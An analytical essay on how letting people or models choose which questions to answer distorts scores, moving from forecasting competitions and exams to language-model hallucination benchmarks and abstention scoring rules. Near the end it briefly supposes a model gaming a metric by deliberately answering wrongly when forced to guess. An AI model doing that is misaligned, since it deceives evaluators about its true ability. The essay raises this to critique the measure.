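Moore, Swift and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give participation figures for the project's first three years.

| Year | Questions asked | Average number answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 47 | 46% |
| 2 | 172 | 72 | 42% |
| 3 | 233 | 55 | 24% |

Some people answered far more questions than these averages. One group, probably the superforecaster teams judging by its size, answered about 123 questions per member in the second year and 125 in the third. In the second year, its members averaged 809 forecasts each, counting updates, compared with 149 for all participants. But superforecasters skipped questions too. In the data that *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) used, between 17 and 34 of them answered each question.

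Some questions were also much more popular than others. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) reports an average of 1,441 forecasts per question in the first year, with a standard deviation of 668. Part of that spread comes from how long each question was open, since the count includes updates.

The volunteers had already selected themselves by signing up. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and applicants had to complete about two hours of tests. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that the 743 participants they studied were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. In a follow-up competition in 2018, 1,939 people registered with one research team, but only 559 made a forecast. Those who made at least five forecasts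 answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions.

The project's incentives probably affected these numbers. Everyone who met the minimum of 30 questions in a year received $250, regardless of accuracy. Someone who only wanted the money could stop after 30 and had no reason to care which 30. A leaderboard also showed the top 100 forecasters in each experimental group.

*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants were told to minimise their average Brier score over the events they chose to forecast. Taken literally, this goal rewards picking easy questions. But the leaderboard filled in a score for every day a member had no forecast. According to Moore and colleagues, this score was the average for the member's group or team (one participant recalled a median instead). Members therefore had to beat that average to climb the leaderboard, rather than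 find easy questions.

People showed little sign of waiting for questions to become easier. Among questions open for at least two weeks, every group in the first two years made more forecasts in a question's first week than in its last. In the second year, the probable superforecasters each made 119 first-week forecasts and 52 last-week ones. In the third year, two of the three ordinary groups made more forecasts in the last week, but many of those could have been updates to earlier forecasts. The leaderboard gave members no reason to wait, because it scored days without a forecast at the group's average.

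### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same right and wrong answers. If person i has ability θᵢ, question j has difficulty δⱼ and P is the chance of a right answer, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θᵢ − δⱼ.

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

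A forecaster gives a probability, not a right or wrong answer, so Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted the method. They start with the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and convert it to a scale with no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 84% becomes 1, and 31% becomes −0.5. The converted forecast y is then

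yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + error.

Here μⱼ is the average converted forecast on the question, so a high value means an easy question. The forecaster's ability, θᵢ, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across forecasters. The question's discrimination, λⱼ, is how strongly ability affects forecasts on it.

Suppose the average forecaster gave 69% to the right outcome on a question. If λ is 0.4, a forecaster one standard deviation above average would typically give 82%, and one equally far below average would give 54%. If λ is 0.05, they would give 71% and 67%, so their answers would reveal almost nothing about who is better. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, suggest the oil price as an example of a question with a low λ, because it is so unpredictable that skill hardly helps.

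The model can rank a forecaster above someone with a better Brier score. Suppose F gives 90% to the right outcome on a question where 90% is average, and G gives 65% on one where 50% is average. F's loss is 0.01 and G's is 0.12, but only G has done better than average. With λ at 0.4 and an error standard deviation of 0.8, the model puts F's ability at 0 and G's at 0.19. If G did equally well on forty such questions, the estimate would rise to 0.88. Each forecaster's estimate starts at average and moves far from it only with a lot of evidence, so one lucky forecast can't put someone at the top. Metaculus's imaginary questions with a score of zero have a similar effect.

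Merkle and colleagues also let a question become easier as its closing date approaches. With t days left, they replace μ with

b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t),

where b₀ is how easy the question is long before it closes, b₁ is how easy it is at the end, and b₂ controls the speed of the change. If the average forecaster would give 50% to the right outcome a year ahead and 90% on the last day, someone who says 70% is above average a year ahead but below average on the last day. People who answer late therefore get less credit for the same forecast.

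Difficulty here differs slightly from the expected loss p(1 − p). If almost everyone gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the question counts as very hard in the model, even if 5% was the right probability.

The model would also be a bad scoring rule if forecasters knew they were being judged by it. Let z(r) be the converted value of a report r. Since z(1 − r) = −z(r), a forecaster who believes an event has a chance p expects a converted forecast of

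p·z(r) + (1 − p)·z(1 − r) = (2p − 1)·z(r).

If p is above one half, this keeps rising as r approaches 100%. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely expects 0.05 from reporting 60% and 0.47 from reporting 99%. So if λ is the same whichever way the question resolves, she should exaggerate as much as she can. The volunteers were trying to get good Brier scores, so this incentive didn't affect their forecasts, but the ability estimates may still have overrated overconfident people.

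Bo and colleagues built an alternative model around the Brier score for this reason. It estimates a forecaster's expertise from a weighted sum of their Brier scores, with more weight on questions that separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. They fitted the model to data from the project's first three years, and its estimates predicted Brier scores and activity levels in the fourth year better than the earlier model or a plain average did.

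### The problem the first models avoided

Both teams avoided most of the selection problem by studying people who skipped few questions. Merkle and colleagues had data from 1,593 participants and 199 questions, but fitted their model to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. Bo and colleagues used the same 241 people, though they count 157 questions. In that subset, 8% of the possible forecasts were missing, compared with almost 66% in the full three-year data.

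Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on the data they have, not on the missing value itself. Skipped questions meet this condition if, for instance, people answer fewer economic questions but would have done as well on the skipped ones as the model predicts. A forecaster who skips a question because she knows nothing about it breaks the condition, since her forecast would probably have been worse than predicted. The model then overestimates her ability.

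Merkle and colleagues thought it unlikely that the full data met this condition. They also warned that frequent forecasters surely differ from occasional ones, so including the occasional ones would probably change the estimates. The models' good results therefore come from frequent forecasters, for whom an adjustment mattered least.

### What the choice to answer reveals about ability

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, then added data to the model on which questions each person chose to answer. The model treats the forecasts much as the earlier version did, with a simpler adjustment for time. They found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that knowing who answered what improved the estimates of ability even after taking the forecasts themselves into account.

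A simplified calculation shows how the choice to answer a question can be evidence of ability. Suppose half the members of a site are good forecasters, who have a 60% chance of answering each question, and half are poor forecasters, who have a 40% chance. If we know that someone answered a particular question but haven't seen her forecast, the odds that she is good are 60 to 40. If we know only that she answered 30 questions out of 50, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

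Those odds are far too extreme, because the calculation treats each choice as separate evidence. A free month or a new baby can affect many of a person's choices at once, however good they are at forecasting. A model that credits people for answering more questions can therefore overrate those with more free time.

People can answer more or fewer questions for reasons unrelated to talent. In the project's second year, the average number of questions answered ranged from 59 to 83 across its four main experimental groups. The project had assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups should have started out about equally talented. They differed in whether members had training and whether they worked in teams, and these conditions seem to have affected how many questions people answered.

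Good forecasters answered more questions, whereas people trying to lower a plain average would be expected to do the opposite. By Sempere and Lawsen's first theorem, the better a forecaster's average, the more questions she should skip. But the volunteers may still have been trying to improve their scores. Under the project's leaderboard, a good forecaster could expect to beat the group's average on more questions than a poor one, so she had reason to answer more. We also can't tell from the number of questions people answered whether they preferred easy ones.

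Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could give forecasters a new incentive to take part. If forecasters knew that answering more questions raised their estimated ability, they would presumably answer more, whether or not they were skilled. The number of answers would then become weaker evidence of skill, which is a familiar problem when a by-product of skill is used as a target.

Schuler and colleagues propose a more direct incentive, a score that treats every day without a forecast as the worst possible forecast. In their example, a forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer, but only on the second of two days, gets a loss of 0.90 on Brier's doubled scale. Someone who said 50% on both days would get 0.50. The rule gives everyone a strong reason to answer early, but it ranks a well-informed forecaster who answers late below someone who knows nothing.

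All these models also assume that one general forecasting skill applies to every question. If so, it doesn't matter much which questions a person answered, because they all measure the same skill. Schuler and colleagues point out that a person may know more about cars than about insurance, and suggest letting ability vary between questions. That is more realistic, but a person's answers then provide less information about how they would have done on the questions they skipped.

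### Crowds that choose their own questions

Selection makes individual scores harder to compare, but it can improve the forecast a site gets by combining its members' answers. Suppose a site asks 100 people a question with two possible answers. Twenty know the answer, and the other 80 share a misconception, so only 30% of them choose correctly. If everyone has to answer, 44 people are right and the majority is wrong.

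Suppose people can now skip the question. If 90% of those who know the answer respond, but only 30% of the others do, there are 42 answers and about 25 of them are right. Most of the answers are now right, although nobody has learned anything. Skipping raises accuracy only if people have some idea of what they don't know. If 90% of the others also answered, only 44% of the answers would be right, the same as when everyone had to answer.

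In *Making a Wiser Crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers (2018) compared crowds whose members chose which questions to answer with crowds whose members had no choice. They found that the crowds with a choice gave more accurate answers, and they attribute this to people using their private knowledge of what they know when they choose.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to forecasting. In two later experiments, researchers limited which questions novice forecasters recruited online could choose, and found no evidence that this did harm. This may be because people can often tell whether they know a fact, but find it harder to tell whether they can forecast an event better than others. If so, a forecasting site could ask members to cover neglected questions without losing much accuracy.

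Free choice also leaves some questions with few answers. If a site's operators want a good forecast on every question, they have to weigh better-informed answers on the popular ones against having few forecasters on the rest.

### Professional forecasters who don't reply

The European Central Bank regularly asks a panel of professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment, and in each round some of them don't reply. Víctor López-Pérez found that fewer reply when uncertainty about the economy rises. Forecasters who are individually more uncertain also seem less likely to reply. He concluded that one shouldn't assume the replies are missing at random.

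This can make economists look more certain than they are. Suppose half the members of a panel would give inflation forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points and half would give 0.8, so that the average is 0.6 if everyone replies. If 90% of the confident half reply but only 60% of the uncertain half do, the average falls to 0.56. The gap between the two response rates may grow in a crisis, when people most want to know how uncertain the outlook is.

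The economists are probably not gaming their scores deliberately. The bank publishes individual replies without names, so an economist gains little public credit for a good record on the survey. She may abstain because she has no view she trusts, or because a forecast takes more work in a confusing quarter. López-Pérez's result fits both explanations.

In *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997), Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found that stock analysts tend to start covering companies they view favourably and stop covering those they view unfavourably. The published forecasts can therefore be too optimistic on average even if every analyst reports honestly. If five analysts expect a company's profits to grow by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the average is 6%. If the two most pessimistic drop the company, the average rises to 8%.

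Here the forecast is missing because of its content, not its difficulty. An analyst may be very confident that a company will do badly and still stop covering it, because negative reports could damage her employer's relationship with the company or because her clients have no interest in a stock they wouldn't buy. Neither reason has anything to do with getting a low Brier score. Adjusting scores for difficulty wouldn't remove the bias, because the pessimistic forecasts would still be missing.

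Analysts' specialisation also makes them hard to compare. Bo and colleagues give the example of one analyst who covers carmakers and another who covers telecommunications. The two analysts have no companies in common, so their scores may differ only because one industry is more predictable. An item response model can compare them only if other analysts cover companies in both industries and forecasting both takes the same skill.

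### What test takers do with the right to skip

Researchers can learn more from tests, because they can also collect answers to the questions people skip. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith did this in a 1996 study of memory. They first required people to answer every general-knowledge question and say how confident they were in each answer. People then went through the questions again and could skip any they liked, gaining money for right answers and losing it for wrong ones.

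People mostly gave the answers they were confident about and withheld the rest, as if they were applying an answer threshold. When the penalty for wrong answers was higher, they raised the threshold, so a larger share of their answers was right but they gave fewer right answers in total. A person's accuracy on the questions she attempts can therefore vary widely with her threshold, even if her knowledge stays the same. Suppose someone faces 100 questions and accurately judges her chance of getting each one right. She is 95% sure on 40 of them, 60% sure on 30 and 20% sure on the other 30.

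| Rule she follows | Questions answered | Expected right answers | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Answer if more than 90% sure | 40 | 38 | 95% |

Both the last column and the number of right answers depend on where she sets the threshold as well as on what she knows. Someone who saw only the last column might think these were three people with very different knowledge, and ranking them by the number of right answers would reverse the order.

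The accuracy gains from skipping also depend on how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith included a set of deceptive questions, on which people tend to be confident in a wrong answer. Being allowed to skip these questions improved accuracy much less, because people willingly gave the wrong answers. The misinformed crowd in the earlier example fails for the same reason if its members are confident.

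People with the same knowledge also differ in how willing they are to guess. Katherine Baldiga's experiment in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) used questions from a practice SAT, the American college entrance test. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the task was described as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. The men and women didn't differ in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

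Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored lower on the test. Suppose a test has 50 questions and the classic penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Two students are each certain of 20 answers and have a 40% chance of being right on each of the others, so guessing on one of those earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25 points on average. A student who answers everything can expect 27.5 points, while one who leaves 15 of the uncertain questions blank can expect 23.75, even though they know the same amount.

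These results strengthen the case for removing the penalty from exams that are meant to measure knowledge. If the examiner also wants to measure how well students know when to skip a question, she should report that separately, because a cautious student who knows a lot and a bold student who knows less would look the same on a single score.

### Telling the explanations apart

People may choose a question because it will improve their score, the topic interests them, they know something about it, or it takes little effort. These reasons often go together. Someone who enjoys reading about Turkish politics will know more about it, find the questions quicker to answer, and probably score well on them. A record of the questions they answered can't show which reason came first.

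Researchers can separate people's reasons for choosing a question only by changing one of those reasons or by observing something besides the choice. To test whether people are seeking a better score, researchers could change the scoring rule and see whether people choose differently. To test whether people choose questions they know more about, researchers could make them answer questions they would have skipped and compare those answers with the ones they chose to give. If people are avoiding effort, their choices should depend on how long a question takes, even when the topic and the score stay the same. If they choose out of interest, they should keep choosing the questions that interest them when answering brings no reward.

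| Study | What it can show | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle and colleagues | Better forecasters answer more questions | Any of the four reasons |
| Bennett and colleagues | A choice of questions makes a crowd more accurate | Knowledge from greater interest or effort on chosen questions |
| López-Pérez | Fewer forecasters reply when uncertainty is high | Lack of knowledge from the extra effort of forecasting |
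| McNichols and O'Brien | Coverage depends on how favourable an analyst's view is | Business motives from interest or effort |
| Koriat and Goldsmith | People respond to confidence and to the cost of errors | Interest and effort, which the study didn't set out to test |
| Baldiga | People with equal knowledge differ in willingness to guess | What causes the part that attitudes to risk don't explain |

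The two test experiments give the clearest evidence that scoring affects whether people answer. But participants were responding to a stated penalty, as the rule's designer intends, rather than exploiting the score by choosing easy questions. Baldiga's result also doesn't fit any of the four reasons well, because the people who skipped more questions lost points by doing so.

There is little evidence that forecasters deliberately pick easy questions to improve their scores. Bo and colleagues write that one can "safely assume" forecasters choose strategically, and say forecasters prefer events that seem easy or on which they believe they have expertise. This is plausible, but it is a premise of their model that they don't test. It also combines two motives with different consequences. Forecasters who answer questions they know about contribute information, while those who answer only near-certain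 questions contribute very little.

The suspicion also comes up in informal discussion. One comment in the online exchange *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* is that Good Judgment Open rewards relative scores as well as plain ones. A later comment is that the phrase applies as much to forecasting firms, which could learn to ask questions that look harder than they are. Neither comment includes data. The forecasters who have admitted to strategic behaviour described other tactics, such as skewing forecasts, as the Kaggle winner did, or no longer sharing information in comments, as the Metaculus member did.

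When Metaculus tried different minimum numbers of questions for its leaderboard, the winners were always people just above the minimum. Luck in short records explains this better than deliberate targeting does, because members could hardly have been aiming at every minimum the designers tried.

Selection can distort a ranking even if nobody intends it. A forecaster who follows only countries with stable governments, because she used to live in them, will get a low average Brier loss, just as someone who searched the site for near-certainties would. For someone adjusting the scores, her motive matters less than how she would have done on the questions she skipped. Her motive matters more to someone choosing a scoring rule, because a new rule will change the behaviour of people chasing points but may not affect people following their interests.

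An experiment could settle much of this. A site could randomly assign new members to one of two leaderboards, one ranked by plain average Brier loss and the other by total relative score, and let both groups choose from the same list of questions. If people choose questions to improve their scores, members on the first leaderboard should choose more near-certain questions, especially once their averages are good. The site could also pay members afterwards to forecast a random sample of similar questions on topics they had skipped, which would show whether they had been avoiding questions they knew less about.

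## Grading language models that may decline to answer

A language model that doesn't know the answer to a test question can guess or say "I don't know". Unlike a volunteer forecaster, it won't skip a question because it is busy or bored. But developers use test scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release, so if the score rewards guessing, they will tend to end up with models that guess.

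### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests score models by accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so the answer threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models still produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations.

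*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking an open-source model for one author's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right. On 365 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which would give it a higher expected accuracy than a model that abstains on all of them.

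Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining if a grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Whatever the model's beliefs, at least one possible answer must have some chance of earning a 1, so its expected score is above 0.

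Kalai and colleagues separately explain where the falsehoods come from. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. They prove that, under simplified conditions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to make up at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can correct this, but developers have less reason to adopt a correction if it lowers their models' scores.

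Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score an expression of uncertainty lower than a response with hallucinations, because its 10-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains hallucinations. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't achieve much while the main tests reward guessing.

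The proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. That depends on how closely developers follow these scores, which is hard for outsiders to measure. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are probably well placed to judge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but models can abstain, so hallucinations aren't inevitable.

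### Three models and three winners

Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. X gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Y gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. Z gets 5 right and abstains on 95.

| Measure | X | Y | Z | One more answer raises the score if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **50%** | 40% | 5% | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 80% | **100%** | the model's current accuracy on attempted questions |
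| Right minus wrong | 0 | **30** | 5 | 50% |

Each measure ranks a different model first, and a developer could improve a model's rank on any of them without teaching the model anything. Under accuracy, Y should guess on the 50 questions it left blank, and 15 correct guesses would put it ahead of X. Under accuracy on attempted questions, Y should answer only when its confidence is above 80%, and that threshold rises as its accuracy improves. An average Brier loss gives a forecaster the same incentive.

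Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the most sensible ranking here only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores −λ, X scores 50 − 50λ, Y scores 40 − 10λ and Z scores 5. Y leads when λ is between 0.25 and 3.5, X leads below that range, and Z leads above it.

### Scores that count abstentions

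SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2024. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues reported both accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, and combined them in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. If a model attempts M of N questions and gets R right,

F = 2R/(N + M).

X scores 0.50, Y 0.53 and Z 0.10, so neither answering everything nor answering almost nothing wins. But one more answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above R/(N + M), half the current F-score. Y therefore gains from any guess with more than a 27% chance of being right, while a weak model with an F-score of 0.2 has more reason to guess, because it gains from any guess above 10%. Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote plain accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA,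 which isn't what its creators intended.

Wei and colleagues also suggested averaging the scores with a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test on that suggestion for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its index is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

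and a partly right answer counts as 0, like an abstention. The prompt told models to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong, but apparently didn't mention the size of the penalty.

When the test came out, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but answered wrongly on 81% of the rest, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got just 16% right but scored higher, at about −6, because it answered wrongly on only 26% of the rest. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

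Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 edition that removed questions most models could already answer, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Carbon answers wrongly on only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which implies that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

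The ranking of those two models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty were less than about half the credit for a right answer, Fable 5.1 would score higher. A student brainstorming quiz answers might prefer Fable 5.1, while a pharmacist checking doses should prefer Carbon.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It is 100% for X, 17% for Y and 0% for Z. On its own, the rate rewards declining to answer. In the September 2026 results on the *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost every question, had the lowest rate, 1%. In the newer edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't in the top three on the index, which means it got fewer than half the questions right.

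According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its overall model ranking gives 10% of the total weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, instead of using right minus wrong. Out of those 15 points, X scores 5, Y 8.2 and Z 5.5. A model that abstained on every question would score 5, the same as X, which got 50 answers right.

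The combination can even lower a model's score for a right answer. For example, a model might have 68 right answers, 22 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, which is close to Fable 5.1's results. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, its accuracy rises, but its 22 wrong answers are now divided by 31 instead of 32, and its points fall from 8.36 to 8.35. The drop is tiny, but a score meant to measure knowledge shouldn't fall when a model gets more answers right.

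Researchers who train models to abstain have used another combination, a reliability score that Hongshen Xu and colleagues proposed in *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024). It is

coverage × (1 − share wrong) + (1 − coverage) × accuracy,

where both shares are of all questions. The idea is to count avoiding errors more for a model that answers a lot, and to count right answers more for one that answers little. X scores 0.50, Y 0.65 and Z 0.10, which seems reasonable. But since coverage is accuracy plus the share wrong, the formula simplifies to

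accuracy + coverage × (1 − coverage).

The second term is largest when a model answers exactly half the questions, whether or not it gets them right. A model with 50 wrong answers and 50 abstentions scores 0.25, well above Z, which never made a mistake. An extra answer raises the score if its chance of being right is above 2c − 1, where c is the coverage. This threshold is 80% at 90% coverage. Below 50% coverage it is negative, so even an answer that is certainly wrong raises the score. The threshold depends on how many questions the model has answered, not on how much harm an error does.

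### Error rate against coverage

All these scores depend on the model's threshold for answering rather than abstaining. One way to avoid this is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence, rank the answers by confidence, and plot the error rate as coverage, the share of answers included, rises from 0 to 100%, starting with the most confident.

The test taker in the previous section was 95% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of 30, and her confidence was accurate. Her expected error rate is 5% at 40% coverage, 20% at 70% and 38% at full coverage. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, about 0.15 for her. If she had ranked the same answers at random, her expected error rate would be 38% at every level of coverage and the area would be 0.38. A smaller area can therefore mean that a model knows more or that it can better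 tell which of its answers are right.

Early mistakes count heavily because they stay in the running error rate for the rest of the list. A mistake a tenth of the way down the list adds about 22 times as much to the area as one nine-tenths of the way down. A user who always needs an answer would weight both mistakes equally, so the area suits people who can ignore the model's less confident answers.

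A model can't improve its score on this measure by abstaining, because it has to answer every question. But the measure doesn't reward honest probabilities. It depends only on how the model's confidence ranks its answers, so a model that states 99%, 98% and 97% gets the same curve as one that states 95%, 60% and 20% for the same three answers. The curve also doesn't show what the model does when it is free to answer or abstain. And since the measure doesn't adjust for difficulty, adding easy questions to the test shrinks the area under the curve for every model.

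Calibration error, another common measure, compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence, although users would still see all its falsehoods.

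### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty is right for every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The prompt might include a rule that an error loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% credit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If there is no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess.

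This lets a test measure accuracy without making caution look like ignorance, because a cautious model now knows when it is supposed to guess. Kalai and colleagues show the difference with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
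| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy because it guessed on nearly every question. When both models had a reason to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucinations. A model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Kalai and colleagues ran this check on all of SimpleQA with four leading models. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

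| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Right minus wrong, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Right minus wrong, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

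The gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The check lowers this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also lowers accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring is stated, the check raises every score in the table.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. When the prompt told models to guess, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The accuracy gains with the scoring stated come from that step. Under right minus wrong, the original check already helped even when the scoring was not stated, so a penalty alone would have been enough to encourage the check. The open rubric also lets a developer keep reporting accuracy without punishing models for having learned to abstain.

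The table also shows how models respond to the statement itself. Without the check, telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its right-minus-wrong score from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding many answers that would have been right. The models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

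Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Open rubrics test whether a model can control its guessing, but someone still has to decide what it should do when the prompt states no penalty.

### Do announced payoffs change what models do?

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *I-CALM* with prompts that combine a request to state confidence, a set of payoffs, and general principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In their main test, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. By the formula for the answer threshold, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. The payoffs appeared only in the prompt, and nobody paid or retrained the models.

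The questions came from PopQA, a test of mostly obscure facts. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess so they could see whether it had been right to abstain. The last column below shows the result of applying the announced payoffs to the published results for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
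| Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Confidence, payoffs and principles | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0 | none | 0.40 |

The full prompt clearly changed the model's behaviour, but 36% of its answers were wrong. If the model had answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, no more than 30% should have been wrong. It either was overconfident or didn't apply the threshold, and it would have scored higher by always abstaining. It scored highest with the simpler instruction, which didn't mention payoffs.

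That instruction worked less well on other models. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, answered only 0.2% of the questions when given it. Zong, Li and colleagues removed or changed parts of their prompt and found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect, and that asking models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

The main measure of success is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. On this measure, the full prompt beat the best alternative with the same coverage by 28.7% on average over three models. For GPT-5 mini, however, releasing the answers with the highest stated confidence did better.

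The measure's threshold for abstaining is not the same as the one in the prompt. Withholding an answer improves the difference whenever the answer's chance of being right is below the model's accuracy when it has to answer everything. For GPT-5 mini that accuracy was a little under 50%, so the measure rewarded answering many questions on which abstaining was better under the announced payoffs. This explains why the full prompt scores higher than the simpler instruction on this measure (0.44 against 0.35) but lower under the payoffs. A model trained on this measure could also improve its score by deliberately answering wrongly when forced to guess, since its abstentions would then all look justified.

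### Criticisms of a fixed threshold

A threshold treats all answers on the same side of it alike, so an answer with a 51% chance of being right counts as much as one with a 99% chance. Burns (2025) makes this criticism in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* and adds that a threshold ignores how a model splits its remaining probability between wrong answers and "I don't know". For example, two models might each give 40% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but one gives 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", while the other gives 21% and 39%. Burns argues that the first is more dangerous, because its doubt leads it to give false answers instead of abstaining.

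His alternative uses the probability the model gives to every option. In its standard form, the score is

(probability of the right answer − probability of all wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

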